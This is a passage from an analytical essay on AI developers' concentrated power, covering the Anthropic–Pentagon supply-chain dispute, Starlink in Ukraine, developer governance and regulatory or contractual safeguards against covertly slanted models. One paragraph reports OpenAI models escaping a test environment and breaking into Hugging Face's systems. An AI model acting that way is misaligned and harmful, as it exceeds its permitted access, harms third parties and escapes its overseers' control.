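The Washington court has so far sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the second label while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length.

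The judges disagreed mainly about what it means to "manipulate" a system. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system for purposes that include disrupting it. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that the words around "manipulate" limited it to deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that Congress had not meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

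The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential.

Many outside lawyers and former officials have taken Anthropic's side. By late April, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google had backed the company in the Washington court, and no outside party had backed the government. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, noted that the department had invoked a rarely used security law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

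On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one label is void and the other remains in force.

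### Whether Anthropic could have interfered

In a memorandum to Hegseth, Michael argued that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" over the military. He cited the company's ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link that conversation to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the conversation.

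Anthropic replied that it has no access to Claude once a partner has installed it on classified systems, so it can't see how the military uses the model, change it or switch it off. It added that the government tests every version before installation. The majority answered that Anthropic still shapes the model's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that are never updated.

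Both points seem right. The military is better protected with a classified system than a bank is with hosted access, because the developer cannot change the model overnight. But the developer can make changes in each new version, and a customer that refuses new versions falls behind. The third premise, that developers can alter or stop installed models, therefore holds here only when the military takes a new version. Government testers might also miss a slight slant. At the May hearing, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of its supplier could justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Every developer's models are somewhat unpredictable, so that argument would have to rest mainly on the department's distrust.

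Anthropic's lawyers argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract and then subverted the military's systems. This is a good argument that the company was not planning to steer anything. Anthropic set public conditions on access, which is closer to withholding.

### Who had the power

On one reading, Anthropic, a private supplier, tried to limit what an elected government could do. The uses it refused might be lawful, and decisions about weapons and surveillance normally belong to Congress, the president and the courts. Anthropic's limits had applied since the department began using Claude. The department needed months to replace the model, and Hegseth's demand for up to six more months of service suggests that the military could not easily do without it.

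The dispute can also be read as showing that Anthropic had little power, because the state could drop and punish it. The department cancelled the agreement, found three other developers and gave Anthropic a label that Congress had created with Russian and Chinese companies in mind. Anthropic never threatened to switch Claude off. Amodei offered to help with an orderly handover and said he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed an operation.

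Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of the annual revenue the company reported in 2025, so most of that loss would have to come from other customers. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on hosted models still rose in 2026, which suggests that the label was far from crippling.

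The outcome supports the second reading better, at least for a customer as strong as the Pentagon. Anthropic's limits lasted only until the department objected, and the department chose to put up with months of inconvenience during the replacement. Few other customers could do the same. A hospital group that disliked a developer's terms could leave if it had an alternative, but could not order other companies to stop dealing with the developer.

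The dispute also shows that weakening developers does not necessarily spread power more widely. If Henderson is right, developers will learn to accept whatever lawful uses the executive branch demands. The public would then have only the law to protect it from mass surveillance, and Anthropic considered that law out of date. The June 2026 export controls raised the same concern because the government also used its power over a developer in that case.

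### Starlink in Ukraine

A supplier has much more power when its customer has no good alternative. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, for example, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate and to guide drones.

In September 2023 the *Washington Post* published an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in which Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea in 2022 as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated coverage there and had refused an emergency request to do so. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage already extended to Crimea. Refusing to extend a service is less aggressive than cutting it off during an attack, but in both versions a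 private owner's decision stopped a military operation.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a separate incident. Its sources said Musk ordered staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022. Soldiers reportedly lost contact with one another, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If true, this account would be closer to the story that Isaacson withdrew, but it concerns a different place and relies largely on unnamed sources.

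Governments have since gained more influence over the service. In June 2023 the Pentagon said it had contracted SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to block unregistered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using Starlink without permission.

Ukraine still had no comparable satellite network to switch to. The Pentagon could keep using Claude for seven months while it moved to models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but a drone crew that lost its satellite connection had only minutes to find an alternative.

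## Who can restrain a developer

The fifth premise is that outsiders would not notice misuse of a model, or could not prevent it. To restrain a developer, someone has to see what it is doing, be able to stop it, and act before most of the harm is done. Few people or organisations can do all three. An engineer may see a change on the day it happens but have no power to reverse it. A competition authority can fine the company billions, but usually only years later and after somebody has complained.

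### The people who make the change

If xAI's account is right, one employee was enough to change Grok's hidden instructions. Training a slant into a model's weights would normally take more people, because different people prepare the data, run the training and test the result. Developers generally don't publish how many of their staff could make either change.

The number matters because anyone who understands the plan might report it. If each of them does so with a probability of 5%, independently of the others:

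chance of a report if 2 people know = 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

chance of a report if 30 people know = 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Real plotters would do better than this, because they would choose colleagues who agreed with them. They could also divide the work so that few people understood it. An engineer asked to add 500 sample loan recommendations to the training data may think they are correcting an error. If AI agents do more of a developer's programming, fewer people will need to see each change.

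Staff can be powerful when they act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But they used their power to defend their chief executive from the board that was meant to restrain him, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put at risk.

It is much harder for an employee to report a concern alone. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California now protects some AI employees who report a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. A two-point fall in loan approvals wouldn't qualify. Other laws protect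 people who report a suspected crime or a breach of the EU's AI Act, but the employee has to judge whether the slant is illegal, which even a lawyer might find difficult.

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

A board of directors can dismiss executives who order a model to be slanted, so it matters who chooses the board. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Under the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits.

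Anthropic can issue any number of ordinary shares without diluting the founders' votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. By Lichtenberg's figures, they together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to donate 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The special share lapses if the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

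A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would elect a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Four of the five seats are filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That may be less of a weakness for the risks examined here, since a former central banker is well placed to understand what a bank could lose by depending on one supplier.

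The trustees probably would not see a slant in Claude's behaviour. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they have a right to advance notice of certain important board decisions, but they do not run the company or set its strategy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a chain of control in which trustees choose most directors, the directors supervise managers, and managers and staff decide how Claude behaves. To stop a slant, the trustees would have to learn about it, persuade their directors to act and, if that failed, replace them.

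Vacancies weaken the trust further. In early October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' three included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei's side could have won a split vote.

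Other people can also overrule the trust. Before the October filing, a large enough majority of investors could end it, Fortune (2026) reported in June. The agreement that sets out the details is not public. Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure the founders could overrule the trust if employees, who would get their own class of voting share, sided with them. These shares would give Anthropic's staff an unusual formal role, but staff could also use them to help remove a restraint on the company.

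The structure does make a hostile takeover very hard, which matters because a new owner is one of the more likely reasons a developer's motives would change. Once most founders have left, only about a third of the directors would face election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. That would slow a buyer with bad intentions, but also anyone trying to remove bad directors. Anthropic is also using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

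### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has more complete control on paper. It appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, although it held only 26% of the shares after the October 2025 restructuring. The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to delay or stop a model's release.

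The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes the testimony and finds it encouraging, though nobody outside the company knows which models were held up or why. The testimony is still the best public evidence that a developer's internal overseers have stopped anything.

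The same group found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone specifically to help it oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time. By November 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website. Those nine would have to restrain a company whose commercial success they are also responsible for.

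An incident in 2026 shows how much overseers depend on what staff notice. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A committee that meets occasionally could hardly have found out sooner. A slight bias in a model's output would be harder to notice than this attack, because it would leave no stolen passwords or crashed servers to alert anyone.

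The committee may also lack the authority to act against such a slant. Its authority covers "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. A model that favours one industry's loan applications may not count as unsafe or insecure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated the committee's powers, could press OpenAI to interpret those powers broadly, but they would first need to know about the slant.

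The outsiders who now see the most are researchers working inside OpenAI. In November 2026 the company began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They examine the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site, under agreed procedures for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. This access gives them a much better chance of finding a hidden loyalty than a bank with hosted access has. However, they may not look at loan recommendations unless someone makes that part of their job.

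### One person's votes

Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, has no comparable body. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect most of the board. Musk holds enough of them to decide who fills those seats. Before the company offered shares to the public, he had 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Only Class B shareholders can vote to remove him as chief executive or chairman. Investment fund overseers complained in a letter, reported by Fortune (2026), that Musk could therefore be dismissed only if he voted for it himself.

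Elon Musk could order a change to an xAI model and have it running by the next morning, as he did with Grok's answer about Western civilisation. Staff could resign or talk to journalists, and customers could leave, but nobody inside the company could overrule him.

The leaders of other developers have said they dislike having so much power. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power" in the industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he thought it was partly chance who ended up leading these companies. Eight months later, Anthropic applied to give him and his six co-founders a majority of general votes permanently, or at least for as long as three of them remain.

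Amodei's words and the filing are compatible. If Anthropic's founders gave up control, it would pass to investors, who might care less about how the company uses its position. Anthropic has also shown that it will accept losses for its principles, by turning away Chinese-owned customers and refusing the Pentagon's terms. But those were decisions about access, which everyone could see. Outsiders couldn't tell a developer that declined to slant its model from one that slanted it undetected, so declining can't earn a developer much trust.

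Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's foundation board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, a developer's promise to restrain itself is worth most when the developer gives outsiders the means to detect a breach. Without those means, a hospital that uses the developer's model is relying on the character of a few people at the developer, and on those people keeping their jobs.

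### Governments that command as well as restrain

A government can restrain a developer through legislation, prosecution and purchasing. As a large customer, it can ask for terms a clinic would never get. The Pentagon, for example, can test each version of a model before it is installed on classified systems. A government can also act within days, as in June, when an order suspended Anthropic's newest models three days after their release.

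The same powers let a government decide how a model behaves. In the Pentagon dispute, officials wanted a developer to remove its limits on military use. Such an order moves control over the model from a company to a government department and leaves just as few people in charge. Elected officials have a better claim to this control than founders do, but only while courts and legislators can check them, and the courts took months in the Anthropic case.

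Secret government orders are the hardest to check. In early 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had ordered Apple to give it a way into customers' encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain, but the law prevented it from confirming that it had received the order. If a government secretly told a developer to make its model less helpful to people researching a protest movement, the developer's customers might not find out from either of them. Employees who would report a greedy executive might also stay silent about an order they could go to prison for revealing.

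### Rules for outages, prices and switching

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems, report major incidents and plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that these duties cover AI models like any other technology.

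DORA also allows the EU's financial supervisors to designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Of the three leading developers, only Google had a designated business, which supervisors chose for its cloud services.

Britain's Critical Third Parties regime is similar. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the financial regulators then set rules for that supplier. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In July, Shelby wrote that commentators still expected it to designate large AI and cloud companies.

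Both systems are designed mainly to keep services running. For each important service, a British bank has to set an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption it could accept, such as two days without payments. Shelby argues that this misses the typical way an AI model fails, which is to keep answering on time while its answers get worse. If a loan model became slightly stricter with restaurants, the service would keep running and the bank would record no breach.

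Shelby wants firms to set a tolerance for wrong answers too, and to check the model regularly against cases with known answers. That would help against steering as well as accidents. But Shelby admits this is much harder with a hosted model, because a bank can't see inside it and the version may change without notice.

The EU's AI Act regulates models more directly. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code for meeting these duties lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks, but describes it as a model distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, which doesn't fit a biased referral list well. The Act separately bans AI systems that use manipulative or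 deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. That ban might cover a secret deal with a device maker, if investigators found the deal.

Stricter duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, including record-keeping and human oversight, will not apply until December 2027. Fines for general-purpose models can already reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

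| Law | Main concern | What authorities can do | Likely speed | Use against steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Outages and recovery | Inspect designated suppliers, recommend changes and, as a last resort, make firms stop using them | A day for the first report of a major incident, months for oversight | Little, unless a firm notices that its results have changed |
| Critical Third Parties regime | Outages that threaten the financial system | Set rules, investigate, restrict a designated supplier's services | Similar, but only after designation | Little, for the same reason |
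| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation and serious risks | Demand information, test models, order changes, impose fines | Months or years | Some, if the slant is manipulative or causes serious harm |
| Data Act | Switching between cloud services | Enforce customers' right to leave with their data | About three months per customer | None before discovery, but it shortens the exit |
| Competition law | Exclusion of rivals, occasionally prices | Impose fines, order changes in conduct | Years | Some, if the slant favours the developer's own business |

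The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch suppliers since September 2025. They must give at most two months' notice, and the supplier then normally has 30 days to hand over their data. Switching fees end in January 2027. Many hosted models probably count as cloud services under the Act. It should help a hospital recover its stored documents, but the hospital would still have to retest its prompts and retrain its staff, which costs more than recovering the documents.

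Competition law has produced the closest precedent for steering. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service prominently in search results that many people relied on and pushing rival services down. The Commission proved that Google had done this and ordered it to stop, but the inquiry, opened in November 2010, had taken more than six years. In the earlier example, a small change to a model made 8,000 patients a day miss a referral. Over an inquiry of that length, patients would have missed about 19 million referrals.

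Google's rivals also knew that they were losing visitors and had the money to complain, whereas patients who miss a referral lack both that knowledge and the money. A competition authority would have nothing to investigate if a developer won half of a country's hospitals as customers by offering a better product.

None of these laws imposes a general duty not to steer customers' decisions. Fraud and bribery laws cover some cases, such as when Practice Fusion sold influence over its alerts, but they apply only to particular motives, and enforcing them requires evidence from inside the company.

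### What customers can do for themselves

A bank or hospital doesn't have to wait for a regulator. It can ask for protection in its contract and build more into its own systems. Each measure has a cost and misses something:

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version of the model | No improvements, and a forced move when the developer retires it | A slant already in that version, or a change to filters around it |
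| Notice of changes | Staff time to review each notice | Changes the developer hides or thinks too minor to mention |
| Logs of requests, answers and versions | Storage and a greater risk to privacy | Anything that nobody analyses, and patterns visible only across customers |
| Independent testing | Specialists and a supply of realistic cases | Slants in cases nobody thought to test |
| Exit drills | Slower work during each drill | Steering |
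| A second developer | Another contract and regular testing | Mistakes or slants that both models share |
| Weights held in trust | Security, machines and staff to run the copy | A slant already in the weights |

Fixed versions and logs work best together. The fixed version gives the bank a known starting point, and the logs supply the old applications for the before-and-after test described earlier. The bank has to pay to store the logs and has to protect them from thieves, as would a hospital, whose logs would contain patients' notes.

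Exit drills are fairly cheap. If the insurer in the earlier backup example switched its model off for four hours every quarter, it would delay 2,000 claims each time, at a cost of £32,000 a year. The drill would show whether the staff could still do the work. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when a firm has written it down but no longer has the people or skills to use it. One of his examples is a firm that replaces its rule-based payment monitoring system with an AI model and scraps the old one. That firm's risk register may list human oversight for years after it has become impossible.

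A neutral third party could hold a copy of a closed model's weights in trust and release it to customers if the developer went bankrupt or cut them off without an agreed reason. Software buyers have long had similar arrangements for source code. Doing this with weights is harder, because they are a developer's most valuable asset and a thief could run them immediately, without the developer's safeguards. Customers would also need computers that can run a very large model. A government that had ordered the developer to stop supplying them could give the trustee the same order. The arrangement seems most useful for an older model that is still good enough for tasks such as hospital paperwork but no longer worth much to competitors.

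Published rules of behaviour can make testing more precise by giving testers a standard to measure against. OpenAI's Model Spec said in 2025 that its models should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. A bank could check this by asking the model to compare OpenAI with another AI supplier 200 times, swapping only their names. If the model chose the supplier named OpenAI noticeably more often, the bank could point to a broken rule without having to prove a motive. In the United States it could also complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers.

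OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. This may well produce better answers, but it also makes audits harder. Reasonable testers can disagree about whether a summary showed enough care, whereas a test can settle whether the name on a proposal changed its score. A developer can also rewrite its own rules, so customers need to keep copies of the old ones.

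A small clinic can't negotiate most of this alone and, in Emerson's terms, has to join with others. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) recommends that public bodies use their purchasing power to require logs they can export, independent audits, incident reports and a credible plan for leaving. If a national health service won those terms, its smallest clinic would have them too, though it would still need someone to read the logs.

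### Few developers or many

People who want stronger oversight disagree about whether a market with few developers helps or hinders it. Those who think it helps argue that a regulator has a limited number of people who can examine an advanced model, so three companies are easier to watch than 300. They add that large developers can afford security teams and have reputations to lose. If the world needed to slow AI development down, a handful of companies could agree to it and check on each other, whereas a large number of small ones probably could not. A dangerous capability is also easier to keep from criminals if few people have it.

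The argument for having many developers is that no single company, or government pressuring a company, could then do much damage alone. Customers could compare models and switch, and rivals would have a reason to expose a biased model. OpenAI's leaders make a version of this argument. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that a good future can't be one in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability", according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*. OpenAI is itself one of those institutions and has not offered to become smaller.

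Part of the disagreement is about which harm matters more. Suppose, for example, that a regulator has 30 inspectors, each with a 10% chance per year of finding a slant at the developer they inspect. With three equal developers, each developer would have ten inspectors, and with 30, each would have one.

| | 3 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a slant for a year | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% | 90% |
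| Share of all decisions one developer can slant | 33% | 3% |

If every developer is equally likely to slant its model, the market with 30 developers has about 2.6 times as much undetected slanting overall as the market with fewer. But those slants would point in different directions and partly cancel out, and none would give anyone control over more than a thirtieth of decisions. Having fewer developers would therefore reduce the total number of bad decisions but increase the power that one company could gain.

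The arguments for having few developers and for having many both rely on assumptions that may fail. The argument for few assumes that the regulator stays independent. Two companies make most of the world's large passenger jets, yet the American aviation regulator left much of the safety certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Boeing staff misled the regulator about a flight-control system, and two crashes involving that system killed 346 people. If there are few AI developers, the regulator's experts may also have worked for the companies they inspect, or hope to work for them later.

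The case for having many developers assumes that they are independent, which they would not be if all 30 built on one open-weight model. Inspectors might also do better than the arithmetic suggests, because with 30 developers they could compare models with one another. Going from three suppliers to six or eight would probably reduce any one developer's power a good deal while leaving a regulator able to watch them all, but nobody has tested which number best balances the two.

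### Whether anyone can contest a decision

Marciniak proposes a different test, under which concentrated power is most troubling when the people it affects cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change supplier or get somebody to review it. *Contestability* means being able to do these things in practice. The test doesn't depend on the number of companies, so a second product on the market is not enough if a hospital would need two years to switch to it.

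The test is useful because it doesn't count a developer's size against it and applies equally well to a government that has taken control of a model. It also shows that a market can be contestable for a bank but not for its borrowers. A bank that keeps good logs and has a second developer available may be able to question its model, refuse an update and switch developers. A restaurant owner whose loan the bank declines did not choose the model and can't replace it. If the owner refuses to let an AI handle the application, the only result may be a longer wait.

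European law gives the owner some help, because people generally have a right to human review when a fully automated decision affects them significantly. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a bank can't always avoid the rule by having an employee formally reject the application.

People can have a legal right and still be unable to use it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. A later state review found that 93% of about 22,000 fully automated accusations were wrong. People could appeal, but the agency had sent many notices to online accounts they no longer checked, and some learned of the accusation only when the agency took their wages or tax refunds. MiDAS was much simpler than a modern AI model, but appeals still failed because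 notices didn't reach people and deadlines passed.

Appeals are better suited to correcting individual mistakes than to detecting small changes across many cases. If a bank misreads one restaurant's accounts, the owner can show the mistake and a reviewer can correct it. But a reviewer who takes one case at a time can't see that loan approvals for all restaurants have fallen by two percentage points. Contesting that change requires pooled records and the authority to demand an explanation from the developer. A regulator is far more likely than a borrower to have both.
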